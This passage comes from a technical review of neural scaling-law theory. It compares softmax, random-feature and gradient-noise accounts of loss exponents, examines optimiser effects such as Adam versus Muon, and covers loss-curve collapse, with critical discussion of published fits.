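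The researchers tested the two remaining explanations with a 128-layer teacher and students of 6 to 48 layers. When the teacher's layers were all different and random, the students' loss fell roughly as 1/depth. Averaging predicts this because the average of ℓ independent errors is proportional to 1/√ℓ, and the loss depends on the square of the error.

When the teacher's layers were identical, its hidden state followed a smooth path, and well-trained students had a depth exponent close to 3. Each of a student's ℓ steps deviates from the path by about 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, they add up to about ℓ^(−3/2), so the squared error is about ℓ^(−3).

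The difference between exponents of 1 and 3 distinguishes the two mechanisms only if training finishes. Early in training, students following the smooth path also had an exponent near 1, and peaked outputs kept it there for longer. Language models have peaked outputs and rarely train to convergence, so an exponent of 1 could come from either mechanism. The case for averaging therefore depends heavily on the weak correlation between updates. Liu and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out other mechanisms, and that groups of layers may still have different functions, with averaging inside each group.

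Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, investigated why layers would behave this way. Their networks had to find the two examples in a context most similar to a query and average their labels. With ordinary softmax attention, the loss above its floor fell roughly as 1/depth for every data distribution they tried. With linear attention, which cannot focus on a few tokens, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers. On an easier task that required only the closest example, linear attention gave power laws whose exponents depended on the data, while one layer of softmax attention solved it completely.

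The design of the softmax network makes this result less surprising. Every layer read the same unchanging context, and the network averaged the layers' contributions to make its prediction. The loss was therefore exactly the error that all layers shared plus their disagreement divided by the depth. But the experiment also showed that the shared error and the disagreement both settle to constants as depth grows, which the arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of 1/depth scaling in networks closer to standard transformers.

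### Combining the three terms

Liu and Gore add the three penalties together:

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L0

where m is the width, ℓ is the depth and L0 is the irreducible loss. The sum ignores interactions between the terms, so it should be accurate only for large, well-trained models.

A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. With this number N fixed, doubling the width leaves room for only a quarter of the layers. Substituting ℓ = N/(12m²) into the width and depth terms and setting the derivative to zero gives the best shape:

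m/ℓ = c₂/(2c₃)

The best ratio of width to depth is therefore the same at every size, and at that ratio the width term is twice the depth term. Since m and ℓ grow in proportion, N is proportional to m³, and both terms fall as N^(−1/3).

To get from training time to data, Liu and Gore assume that dynamic time is proportional to the number of training tokens D. The formula then has the standard form, with both exponents equal to one third:

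L = c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3) + L0

When the exponents are equal, the optimal N and D both grow as the square root of compute, so the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). The optimal number of tokens per parameter is constant at (c_D/c_N)³. At this optimum, the data, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3:2:1.

The link between τ and D depends on the recipe. Developers often use larger batches for longer runs and raise the learning rate roughly in proportion to the square root of the batch size. If the batch size grew as the square root of D, for example, τ would grow only as D^(3/4), and the data exponent would be 0.25. Liu and Gore think good tuning keeps τ nearly proportional to D, but a forecaster would have to check this for each ladder.

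### Tests on Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer

Liu and Gore usually fix the exponents at their theoretical values and fit only the coefficients and L0. The table shows the results of fitting the exponents as well. The first Chinchilla row comes from the depth study by Liu and colleagues, and the other measurements come from Liu and Gore.

| Models | Time or data exponent | Width exponent | Depth exponent | Model-size exponent |
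|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0.333 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Pythia, four models | 0.31 to 0.37 | – | – | – |
| Chinchilla, about 200 runs | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | – |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – |
| Farseer, 324 runs | 0.349 ± 0.009 | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

All the estimates are near the predictions, and no other theory of language-model scaling has come this close on so many quantities. The agreement is still looser than the stated errors allow. Farseer's model-size exponent, 0.30, is more than three standard errors below the predicted one third. With an exponent of 0.30, halving the size penalty takes ten times the parameters instead of eight. The two Chinchilla fits use the same reconstructed data, yet their data exponents differ by 0.04, four times the error given for either. The choice of runs and fitting method evidently adds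 uncertainty that those errors don't include.

Liu and Gore also left out under-trained runs, because the formula should hold only late in training. They dropped the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data, the 80 Farseer runs (out of 404) with the highest loss, and the first one or two checkpoints of each Pythia model. Excluding under-trained runs is sensible, but for Chinchilla and Farseer they chose the cutoff that gave the smallest standard errors with the exponents already fixed. Those errors shrink when the remaining points lie close to the assumed curve, so the choice favours the theory. A cutoff set in advance, such as a minimum number of tokens per parameter, would be more convincing.

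The evidence on width and depth is weaker. For Pythia, the width and depth terms come from a fit of three constants to only six models. Farseer's models all have the same ratio of width to depth, so a fit to them cannot separate the two terms. That leaves Chinchilla, where the depth exponent's standard error of 0.2 or 0.3 is small enough to reject the smooth-path value of 3 but too large to establish a value of 1.

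The coefficients have no theory behind them yet, and they vary between families:

| Fitted with fixed exponents | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data coefficient | 2,178 ± 421 | 1,084 ± 11 | 918 ± 6 |
| Width coefficient | 539 ± 52 | 381 ± 8 | – |
| Depth coefficient | 7.26 ± 1.11 | 2.98 ± 0.21 | – |
| Best ratio of width to depth | 37 ± 7 | 64 ± 6 | – |
| Best tokens per parameter | 60 ± 38 | 36 ± 2 | 21.3 ± 0.5 |

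Some of this variation comes from different tokenizers and test texts, and Pythia's large batches may explain part of its high data coefficient. By the formula, doubling or halving the best ratio of width to depth raises the reducible loss of a compute-optimal model by only about 3%, so the exact shape matters little in practice.

The best number of tokens per parameter is more sensitive because it depends on the cube of a ratio of coefficients. When Liu and Gore fitted the same 235 Chinchilla runs with a single term for model size instead of separate width and depth terms, the model-size coefficient rose from 327 to 374. This lowers the best number of tokens per parameter from 36 to about 24, a change six times the stated error.

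Fixing the exponents seems to make forecasts of the loss more consistent. At 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute, with 20 tokens per parameter, these two versions of the formula predict losses of 1.84 and 1.82. The original Chinchilla fit and its 2024 refit, both with free exponents, gave 1.77 and 1.86. The theory doesn't give a value for the irreducible loss, which is 1.785 in one version and 1.762 in the other. That gap accounts for most of the remaining difference between their forecasts.

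### The conflict over the data exponent

With an exponent of one third, halving the data penalty takes eight times as much data. Cagnetta and colleagues derived smaller exponents from text statistics, 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, with which halving the penalty takes about 42 and 136 times as much data.

Liu and Gore reconcile the two exponents by assigning the data-dependent one to early training, when softmax is still nearly linear, and one third to later training. But if both limits act at once and their losses add up, the steeper term fades first, so the curve should follow the opposite order, starting near one third and flattening towards 0.14 or 0.19. Their reconciliation works only if the limit from text statistics weakens as training continues.

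That could happen if the true exponent from text statistics is larger than one third. Liu and colleagues object that Cagnetta and colleagues' analysis ignores the irreducible loss. De Giuli's fits include it, and would raise the WikiText prediction to about 0.48. That figure is only suggestive, but if the exponent is that high, softmax would be the slower of the two limits, so one third would be the correct exponent late in training.

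Kühn and colleagues describe another way both sides could be right. They imagine a network that learns many separate tasks whose frequencies follow a power law with tail index a. Each task's error falls with an exponent of one third, but the total error falls with the smaller of one third and 1 − 1/a. The second value is the data exponent from the frequency theory, and it is smaller when a is below 1.5. But a network that can represent only the common tasks approaches its own error floor with an exponent of one third. Individual Pythia runs could therefore show an exponent of one third even if a series of ever larger models followed a slower law set by the data.

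Pythia's time coefficients are evidence against this explanation. If a is below 1.5, larger networks should have a larger time coefficient, because they learn more of the rare, slowly learned tasks. Liu and Gore found nearly the same coefficient in eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with a standard deviation of about 5%.

Barkeshli and colleagues found different data exponents for web text and for random walks, which counts against strict universality. But their two-layer networks may be too small, or the random walks too unpredictable, to belong to the same universality class as large language models. Liu and Gore have not defined the class precisely enough to tell.

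### An experiment that could decide

The most direct test would be to train one architecture, with one recipe, on several texts whose statistics predict clearly different exponents. Each model would be large enough that its size hardly limits the loss, and would train without repeating any text until its predictions were well into the peaked range. Liu and Gore's account predicts a late exponent of about one third for every text, with only the coefficients differing, while Cagnetta and colleagues' account predicts that the exponents will differ in the order given by the text statistics.

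Over a 1,000-fold increase in data, an exponent of one third divides the reducible loss by 10, and an exponent of 0.185 divides it by 3.6. That difference is easy to see if the irreducible loss is known, but an incorrect estimate of that loss could hide it. Researchers could avoid this problem by using text generated by a large language model, because they would know the probability of every token and could calculate the irreducible loss instead of fitting it.

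A second experiment would separate the effect of more data from that of longer training, which increase together in a single pass. Liu and Gore believe that pretraining is limited by the number of steps, and that once a dataset is large and varied enough, reusing it could keep lowering the loss. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, a fixed set of tokens reveals correlations only up to a certain distance, however many passes the model makes. Training for the same number of steps on different amounts of distinct text would show which limit applies, and at what scale. The later work on attention and on noisy training tested the softmax mechanism but made neither comparison.

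## Exponents derived from gradient descent in solvable models

The softmax theory derives its exponent from how gradient descent trains a single layer. Older work analyses gradient descent on a linear model, which is simple enough to solve for the loss at every step. This work derives separate exponents for training time, model size and data, and shows how a different optimiser affects them.

### The random-feature model

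Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, describe each input as a long list of uncorrelated features. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the features, sometimes with added noise. Two constants describe the data:

- The variance of the kth feature is proportional to k^(−b). A large b means that a few strong features account for most of the variation in the inputs.
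- The kth feature's contribution to the initial loss is proportional to k^(−a). This a plays the same role as the tail index in the frequency theory.

The learner receives N random mixtures of the features instead of the features themselves. Gradient descent adjusts one weight for each mixture to reduce the squared error, so N is the number of parameters. The model is a simplified version of lazy training, in which a very wide network keeps the features it had at random initialisation and only learns how to combine them.

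The exponents follow in five steps:

1. Gradient descent shrinks the error in each feature at a rate proportional to that feature's variance. Strong features are therefore learned first, and the time needed to learn feature k grows as k^b.
2. After t steps, the model has learned roughly the first K features, where K grows as t^(1/b).
3. As in the frequency theory, the remaining loss is proportional to K^(−(a−1)). Substituting t^(1/b) for K gives a loss proportional to t^(−(a−1)/b).
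4. N mixtures hold enough information to recover only about the N strongest features. However long it trains, the model can't get below a loss proportional to N^(−(a−1)).
5. P distinct examples determine only about P features, so a model that reuses them can't get below a loss proportional to P^(−(a−1)).

Steps 4 and 5 hold unless a is greater than 2b + 1, which Bordelon and colleagues say is rare in natural data.

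If b equals a, the time and size exponents are the same as the frequency theory's exponents for data and model size. Published fits contradict the fixed relation this creates between the two exponents. Letting b differ from a removes that relation but adds a second constant to measure.

Bordelon and colleagues checked the formulas in simulations with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25. With these values, the 10th feature takes about 18 times as long to learn as the first, and the 100th takes about 316 times as long.

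| What limits the loss | Exponent | Value | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | (a−1)/b | 0.40 | 5.7 times |
| Model size | a−1 | 0.50 | 4 times |
| Distinct examples | a−1 | 0.50 | 4 times |
| Compute, split optimally | (a−1)/(1+b) | 0.22 | 22.6 times |

The last row follows from the first two, because halving both the time and size terms requires a model four times as large, trained for 5.7 times as many steps.

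These exponents describe late training. Early on, limited model or dataset size adds an error proportional to 1/N or 1/P, respectively, whatever a and b are. Short runs at increasing scales could therefore show an exponent near 1 for these errors that does not hold later in training.

Reusing data also creates a gap between training loss and the loss on new data. The gap starts at about 1/P and widens as the model fits the peculiarities of its sample. If the model has more parameters than examples, its training loss keeps falling towards zero while its loss on new data levels off or rises. Using fresh examples at every step removes this limit and leaves only the noise from random batches.

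### An uneven split of compute

When b is above 1, the loss falls more slowly with training time than with model size, so extra compute should go mostly to longer training. For compute C, the best number of steps grows as C^(b/(1+b)) and the best model size as C^(1/(1+b)). In the worked case, a run with 100 times the compute should use about 13 times the steps and 8 times the parameters.

Bordelon and colleagues saw support for this in the slightly uneven split that Hoffmann and colleagues had found for language models. That evidence has since weakened because the 2024 refit of Chinchilla's data gives a nearly even split that leans slightly the other way.

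### Phases set by two constants

*4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same model trained on fresh examples and finds two more terms in the loss. One is noise from estimating each update on a small random batch. The other is distortion, which arises when random mixing spreads small parts of the strong features over many weak directions, which the model learns slowly.

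The constants a and b determine which terms matter. Paquette and colleagues divide their possible values into four phases, with three further subdivisions. The table shows the phases with b above 1, expressed in terms of a and b.

| Phase | Condition | Main limits on the loss | Compute exponent | Best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a < b + 1 | Training time and model size | (a−1)/(b+1) | C^(1/(b+1)) |
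| II | b + 1 < a < 2b | Training time and distortion | (a−1)/a | C^((a−b)/a) |
| III | a > 2b | Noise and distortion | 1 − 1/(2b) | C^(1/2) |

In one simulation on the border between Phases II and III, models with 200 to 12,800 parameters had a measured compute exponent of 0.648, compared with a theoretical value of 0.643. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, that difference changes the predicted loss by about 3%. No theory has predicted an exponent this accurately for language models, but the simulation was an easier test because its data met the theory's assumptions exactly and there was no irreducible loss to estimate.

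Even so, exponents measured in these simulations were still drifting after a day of computing on an A100 GPU. Near some phase borders the drift can last far longer. Paquette and colleagues suggest that about 1,000 parameters are enough if an error of 0.05 in the exponent is acceptable. For language models, whose compute exponent is around 0.15, that would be an error of one third.

The best model size grows as the square root of compute in Phase III and in some of the phases with b below 1. Paquette and colleagues suggest that this could be a universal law that explains the Chinchilla rule. Phase III is a poor match for language because its compute exponent is always above one half. With b above 1, an exponent near 0.15 is possible only in Phase I, which lacks the square-root scaling. One subdivision with b below 1 has both the square-root scaling and a small exponent, (a−1)/2.

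### When learning features helps

Bordelon and colleagues tested their first model on image classifiers trained to distinguish animals from objects. They measured b = 2.0 and a = 1.15 from the networks' features at initialisation, and these values give a predicted compute exponent of 0.05. Networks restricted to their initial features followed that prediction closely, but ordinary networks, which can learn new features during training, did much better.

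Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the model to explain the difference by letting gradient descent also change the strength of each feature. Features that help with the task grow stronger, so the model learns faster.

Let s be the time exponent without feature learning, (a−1)/b, and let χ be the new one. Bordelon and colleagues show that stronger features have the same effect as extra training time proportional to t^(2−χ). If χ is below 1, this extra time eventually exceeds t itself, so the loss falls as t^(−s(2−χ)). The exponent must then satisfy χ = s(2−χ), which gives

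χ = 2s/(1+s)

If s is 1 or more, the extra time grows no faster than t, so feature learning lowers only the coefficient. It improves the exponent only when s is below 1, the condition for Phase I. The improvement is largest for the hardest tasks, where the exponent nearly doubles.

In the worked case, s is 0.4 and χ is 0.57. The compute exponent rises from 0.22 to 0.27, so halving the loss takes about 13 times the compute instead of 23. The best split also reverses, with model size growing as C^0.53 and training steps as C^0.47. The uneven split in the first model therefore depended partly on its fixed features.

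Bordelon and colleagues tested the new exponent on nonlinear networks. In one set of experiments, four-layer networks learned functions on a circle, where the researchers could calculate s instead of fitting it. The formula accurately predicted the time exponents for different target functions and activation functions. It also worked on a million artificially generated images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images, the loss followed the prediction at first but later fell faster. The theory may miss this late improvement because the networks it describes can reweight their initial features but not create new ones.

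### Learning-rate schedules

Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws for a Random Feature Model*, return to fixed features but add random noise to the correct answers, similar to the unpredictability of text. A high learning rate then teaches the model faster but leaves its weights jittering around their best values. For a run of T steps at a constant rate η, with batches of m examples and noise of variance σ²,

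loss above the floor ≈ (ηT)^(−(a−1)/b) + σ²η/m

up to constant factors. The best constant rate balances the two terms and gives a time exponent of (a−1)/(a−1+b). Bordelon and Mori used optimal control, a mathematical method for choosing a whole course of action, to find the schedule with the lowest final loss. Its exponent is (a−1)/a when a is larger than b, and (a−1)/b when b is larger.

For a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, the exponent rises from 0.29 to 0.33, and halving the loss takes 8 times the steps instead of 11 times. The best learning-rate schedule in this case falls smoothly to zero, and longer runs should start at a lower learning rate. When b is larger than a, the best schedule stays at the highest stable rate for most of the run and falls only near the end. Developers already use schedules similar to both.

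The exact shape of the learning-rate schedule affects only the coefficient, provided that the starting rate scales correctly with T and the rate falls quickly enough at the end. But a ladder of smaller runs trained at a constant rate would have a different exponent from a properly scheduled target run, so its forecast would get worse the further it extrapolated.

Bordelon and Mori also trained GPT-2-style language models with 125 million parameters. The best starting learning rate fell as the runs got longer, even with a decaying schedule, as the theory predicts when a is larger than b. But they trained with the Adam optimiser, whereas the theory assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient on a random batch.

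### Changing the optimiser in theory

Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser, evens out the strength of an update across the directions of a weight matrix. As with data quality, the compute saved by a better optimiser would grow with scale only if the optimiser changed the exponent.

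Small changes to momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, can change the exponents. Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* that momentum with fixed settings has the same exponents as SGD in the random-feature model. It acts like a higher learning rate. But when b is above 1, the exponents improve if the optimiser averages over a longer history as training continues and shrinks the momentum step at the right rate. In the worked case, this would raise the time exponent from 0.40 to about 0.48. The method also had a better exponent than SGD when training an LSTM, an older type of language model, on text. In their simulations of the random-feature model, Adam appeared to scale like SGD.

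*Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) studies signSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient and is a common stand-in for Adam. SignSGD's compute exponent equals SGD's in Phases I and II and is higher in most of Phases III and IV, where noise limits SGD. With a = 3.4 and b = 1.4, the exponent is 0.71 for signSGD and 0.64 for SGD. Kim and colleagues conjecture that Adam follows the same laws as signSGD, and their simulations support this. If language belongs in Phase I, as its small exponent suggests, then under this theory switching from SGD to Adam should change only the coefficient.

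Ramani and Jain found a much larger effect. With b = 2, the model-size exponent was 0.12 for gradient descent, 0.16 for their stand-in for AdamW, and 0.31 for their stand-in for Muon. They argue that methods like Muon learn weak features sooner and so make better use of a larger model.

However, their gradient-descent runs stopped after 2,000 steps at every model size. With fixed features and squared error, gradient descent would eventually reach nearly the same solution as their strongest method, which solves the problem directly and had an exponent of 0.31. So at least part of the gap comes from unfinished training. The result is still relevant, since language model training also stops early, but it doesn't show that the optimiser changes the limit set by model size.

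Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, reached the opposite conclusion in a single softmax layer. Their co-authors include Liu and Gore, who proposed the one-third law. The paper splits the loss into one part due to underconfident predictions and another due to weights that point in the wrong direction. With SGD, the two parts fell as power laws in the number of steps, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.33. With Adam, the exponents were 0.48 and 0.08, so the model became confident faster than with SGD but corrected the direction of its weights much more slowly.

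No single power law describes an Adam run in this model. But when Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for each amount of data, the best loss fell as a power law in data, with an exponent of 0.341 for both optimisers. They explain this with the rule that twice the first exponent plus the second equals 1, and the tuned data exponent is one third of that sum. The rule held to within a few per cent for all seven optimisers they tried, including Muon.

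Learning-rate schedules didn't change the exponent either, as long as the peak rate stayed within a realistic limit, though they lowered the loss by 30 to 60%. This differs from Bordelon and Mori's result, where a good schedule improves the exponent. The effect of an optimiser or schedule thus depends on what slows learning, which is weak features in the linear model and near-ties between possible answers in the softmax model.

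Lee and colleagues also found that Adam's best learning rate falls with the amount of data, roughly as D^(−0.25), while SGD's stays almost constant. A drift in the best learning rate of GPT-2-style models could therefore come from Adam itself, so it is weak evidence that a is larger than b for text. A ladder that uses one fixed learning rate for Adam could also give the wrong exponent.

### Muon against AdamW on language

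Muon has saved compute in measurements on language models, but the size of the saving varies. Ramani and Jain cite one study in which Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the compute, and another in which carefully scaled methods of this kind kept an advantage of about 1.4 times in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a third, the advantage shrank from about 1.4 times in small models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

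The third study, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), also fitted the standard formula separately for each optimiser. The first three rows below are its fitted constants. The other rows are calculated from its formula, assuming 20 tokens per parameter for the two losses.

| | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Model-size exponent | 0.156 | 0.186 |
| Data exponent | 0.280 | 0.207 |
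| Irreducible loss | 1.732 | 1.806 |
| Compute exponent | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Loss at 1.2 billion parameters | 2.902 | 2.886 |
| Loss at 7 billion parameters | 2.571 | 2.573 |

The study concludes from this fit that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But the predicted gap is only 0.002, smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon).

The separate exponents aren't good evidence of a real difference either. If the irreducible loss is a property of the text, it should be the same for both optimisers, yet the two fitted values differ by 0.07. Errors in some constants have probably offset errors in others, as happens in other five-constant fits. The compute exponents, which depend less on how the fit divides the loss between model size and data, are nearly identical.

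*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) makes comparisons more stable by fitting the exponents once, usually on AdamW runs, and giving every other optimiser its own scaling factors. This method assumes, without testing, that the exponents are the same for every optimiser.

In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026), Muon reached a loss of 2.635 with 1.55 times less compute than AdamW (interval 1.49 to 1.63). Because this saving was measured at a single loss, it could come from a difference in either the coefficient or the exponent. The paper's fit also set the irreducible loss to zero, so its exponents describe the total loss.

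Muon seems to change what a network learns. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measured how the rank of a network's internal representations, roughly the number of independent directions they use, grows with scale. In the low-frequency tail of the data, the exponent for this growth was at least 0.80 with Muon and at most 0.44 with AdamW across the learning rates tested. However, higher-rank representations do not necessarily produce a steeper loss curve.

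Current measurements therefore favour a change in the coefficient but do not rule out a small change in the exponent. Ramani and Jain propose a more direct test in which GPT-2-sized models are trained with both optimisers on ordinary text and on text altered to make its features more equal in strength. If Muon's advantage comes from learning weak features sooner, it should shrink on the altered text.

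### From the solvable model to a transformer

To apply the random-feature theory to language, a forecaster would need a and b for a transformer trained on text. Bordelon and colleagues measured them for image classifiers, but Bordelon and Mori still list practical ways to measure such statistics as future work. Even small errors would matter, since measuring a as 1.20 instead of 1.15 for the image classifiers would raise the predicted compute exponent by a third.

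The published exponents allow a rough check of the theory. If training steps are proportional to tokens, the 2024 refit of Chinchilla's data implies b = 0.95 with fixed features and about 1.55 with feature learning. Both values are below the range of 1.8 to 2.2 that Ramani and Jain give for typical language embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. This comparison can't refute the theory, because the theory's b describes the features of the whole network at initialisation, and embeddings are only one part of the network.

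Squared error is another obstacle, because it resembles cross-entropy only when errors are small. A linear model trained on squared error leaves out the stage when a model is still learning to make confident predictions, and the softmax mechanism depends on that stage.

Bordelon and colleagues acknowledge these limits, along with the assumption of plain SGD, but expect some weaker predictions to hold more widely. They expect feature learning to improve the exponent only on tasks that are hard for the network's initial features. They also expect batch noise to have little effect on the exponent for such tasks, which fits experiments showing that this noise matters little when networks train on fresh data. Finally, they expect an architecture that beats another with fixed features to also win when both learn features, though they say this prediction needs much more testing.

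This is a reasonable defence of the model as an explanation. The model explains why the time exponent differs from the size exponent, why larger models learn faster per step, and why averaging several small models is usually a worse use of compute than training one large one. These predictions could help a developer choose an architecture or design a ladder, but forecasting the loss still requires numerical values for a and b.

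## Whole loss curves predicted from a model of gradient noise

The random-feature theory depends on two constants that are hard to measure for language. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by taking the power laws as given and modelling only what random noise in the optimiser adds to them. The model does not derive the exponents, but it describes the loss throughout a run, not just at the end.

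### One curve for every model size

They trained three scaling ladders, none of them on ordinary text:

| Task | Network | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next pixel of generated greyscale images (CIFAR-5M) | Transformer with 3 layers | About 10 to 80 million parameters |
| Predict the next character in records of chess games | Transformer with 3 layers | About 10 to 80 million parameters |
| Learn an artificial function designed to produce power laws | Multilayer perceptron (a plain network without attention) with 7 layers | Widths of 384 to 2,048 |

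For each ladder, Qiu and colleagues first trained every model at a constant learning rate and estimated its compute-optimal training length, t*, in tokens. This length grows with the number of parameters, p, as p^γ. They call γ the data exponent, but "length exponent" is a clearer name because the loss formula has a different data exponent.

They then rescaled each loss curve by plotting the reducible loss, divided by its value at the end of the run, against x, the fraction of the run completed. Every rescaled curve has to end at 1, but the curves could differ before that. Instead, they were nearly identical for all model sizes, an effect known in physics as scaling collapse.

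Qiu and colleagues judged how close the match was by comparing the spread between model sizes with the spread between repeated runs of one model with different random seeds. At a constant learning rate, the two spreads were about equal. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled curves of different models agreed more closely than the unscaled curves of repeated runs, in some cases for the whole second half of training. They call this supercollapse.

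### Why model size cancels

At a constant learning rate, a sum of two power laws fitted the image models' losses well and the chess models' losses less well:

L(t, p) = L0 + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

Here t is the number of tokens so far, and the units of t and p absorb the coefficients. The collapse follows in four steps:

1. By the same calculation as for the standard formula, the loss for a fixed compute budget is lowest where μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν).
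2. At the end of a compute-optimal run, the data penalty is therefore r times the size penalty, where r = ν/μ. This ratio is the same for every model size.
3. After a fraction x of the run, the data penalty is x^(−μ) times its final value. The reducible loss is then (r·x^(−μ) + 1)·p^(−ν).
4. Dividing by the final reducible loss, (r + 1)·p^(−ν), removes p:

normalized loss = (r·x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

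If both exponents are one third, for example, r is 1, and every model has 1.5 times its final reducible loss after one eighth of its run, whether it has 10 million parameters or 10 billion.

The cancellation works only if the length exponent γ equals ν/μ, its compute-optimal value. Training every model for twice the compute-optimal length would change the shared curve but preserve the collapse. The estimate of the irreducible loss, L0, also has to be right, because any error in it leaves a constant in both the numerator and the denominator that doesn't shrink as models grow. On the image data, the collapse was best when Qiu and colleagues subtracted the fitted L0, and it broke down when they subtracted values far from the fitted one.

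This argument starts from power laws, so it can't explain where they come from or what their exponents should be.

### From a constant rate to another schedule

The sum of power laws no longer fits the loss curve when the learning rate changes during a run. Qiu and colleagues explain the mismatch with a model of gradient noise, the randomness from small batches that makes the weights jitter and so raises the loss.

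Without noise, a model's progress would depend only on dynamic time τ, the sum of the learning rates so far. The cost of the noise is easiest to see in a single direction, in which the loss has curvature h and the gradient noise has variance S:

1. At learning rate η, noise increases the variance of the weight by ηS per unit of dynamic time.
2. Gradient descent pulls the weight back, which removes variance at a rate of 2h times its current value. The variance therefore settles at ηS/(2h).
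3. The extra loss is h/2 times this variance, or ηS/4.

The curvature cancels, so the calculation doesn't require anyone to measure it. Adding up all directions gives an extra loss of ηG/4, where G is the total variance of the gradient noise. A forecaster can then convert a run with constant learning rate η into a prediction for a schedule with rate η′ by comparing them at the same dynamic time:

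new loss ≈ constant-rate loss + k(η′ − η)G′

G′ is the gradient noise under the new schedule, and k should be about 0.25. When the learning rate falls, η′ − η is negative and the predicted loss drops.

For each type of model, Qiu and colleagues fitted a single k to all schedules, model sizes and training lengths, getting 0.21 for the image transformers and 0.26 for the perceptrons. In their plots, the predictions closely followed the measured curves, even for a schedule that rose and fell like a cosine wave, but the researchers do not give an average error. Values of k this close to one quarter support the proposed mechanism, because the fitting procedure was not biased towards that number. However, the predictions may match the curves partly by luck, because the formula leaves out a smaller term for the change in the noise itself, and adding that term sometimes made the predictions worse,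 which the researchers found puzzling.

A more practical problem is that Qiu and colleagues measured G′ during the run whose loss they were predicting. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) object in *Universal scaling law* that this makes the formula hard to use. However, Qiu and colleagues also found that, for a given schedule, the ratio of gradient noise to reducible loss depended on the fraction of the run completed but hardly on model size. A forecaster could therefore measure the ratio on a small model trained with the new schedule, then apply it to a large model's constant-rate curve.

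The same regularity explains why the curves still collapse when the schedule changes. If noise is proportional to reducible loss, a new schedule multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor for every model size, so the normalization still removes the effect of size. But in theory, the noise should be proportional to the total loss when the data is partly unpredictable. Qiu and colleagues leave open why it is proportional to the reducible loss instead.

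Supercollapse also follows from the noise model. Dividing a run's loss at any point by its final loss cancels most of the noise accumulated up to that point. The noise added afterward remains, but it is small when the learning rate is low. The model predicts that the spread between curves is proportional to the square root of the learning rate times the remaining dynamic time, which matched the measurements under many schedules.

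Supercollapse therefore makes the shape of a loss curve very predictable, but not its height. Until a run finishes, a forecaster has to estimate the final loss, which still varies between seeds.

### Detecting faults before the final loss

Badly scaled settings can disturb the collapse even when they hardly affect the final loss. For the chess models, Qiu and colleagues raised the length exponent from its estimated optimum of 1.02 to 1.2. Over an eightfold range of model sizes, this increases the ratio of the largest model's data to the smallest's by about 45%. The fitted scaling law became only slightly worse, but the normalized curves clearly separated. The larger models improved faster early in their runs and more slowly later.

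In another test, they used the same learning rate for perceptrons of every width instead of adjusting it by the maximal update parameterization. The smaller models' final losses were almost the same under both rules, but with the shared rate their normalized curves already differed from one another, so a developer could have found the mistake without training the larger models.

Loss curves can collapse well even when the settings are wrong. If the loss has three or more power-law terms, more than one length exponent can produce a collapse, and only one of them is compute-optimal.

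Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same effect in language models with about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters. It appeared when three settings matched across model sizes: the shape of the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and the fraction of the run over which the AdamW optimiser effectively averages its updates. This fraction depends on the learning rate, weight decay and number of steps. Meta's Llama 2 models varied in both this fraction and tokens per parameter, and their curves do not collapse.

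Bergsma and colleagues used the collapse to find and fix a fault in the training of a model with 1.8 billion parameters. They compared its loss with the normalized curve of a 500-million-parameter model and found that the run had started to go wrong at about 60%, just after it restarted on a different allocation of computers. The smoothed training loss did not rise suddenly until after 90% of the run, which might have suggested repeated data late in training. The actual cause was a numerical error in the loss calculation that appeared only at certain batch sizes per device. After they fixed the code and restarted from before the fault, the run followed the reference curve closely.

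A run can depart from the curve without a fault of this kind. In the runs with 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' training loss fell below the common curve late in training, while their loss on unseen text continued to follow it. A developer who monitors only the training loss could mistake such a gap for a fault.

They also used the common curve to choose settings without finishing every run. They aligned the first part of a large run with a predicted curve based on models of 111 million parameters, then used that curve to predict the final loss. When they tuned weight decay, this method picked a nearly optimal setting after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter model. Choosing the run with the lowest loss so far failed for the smaller model.

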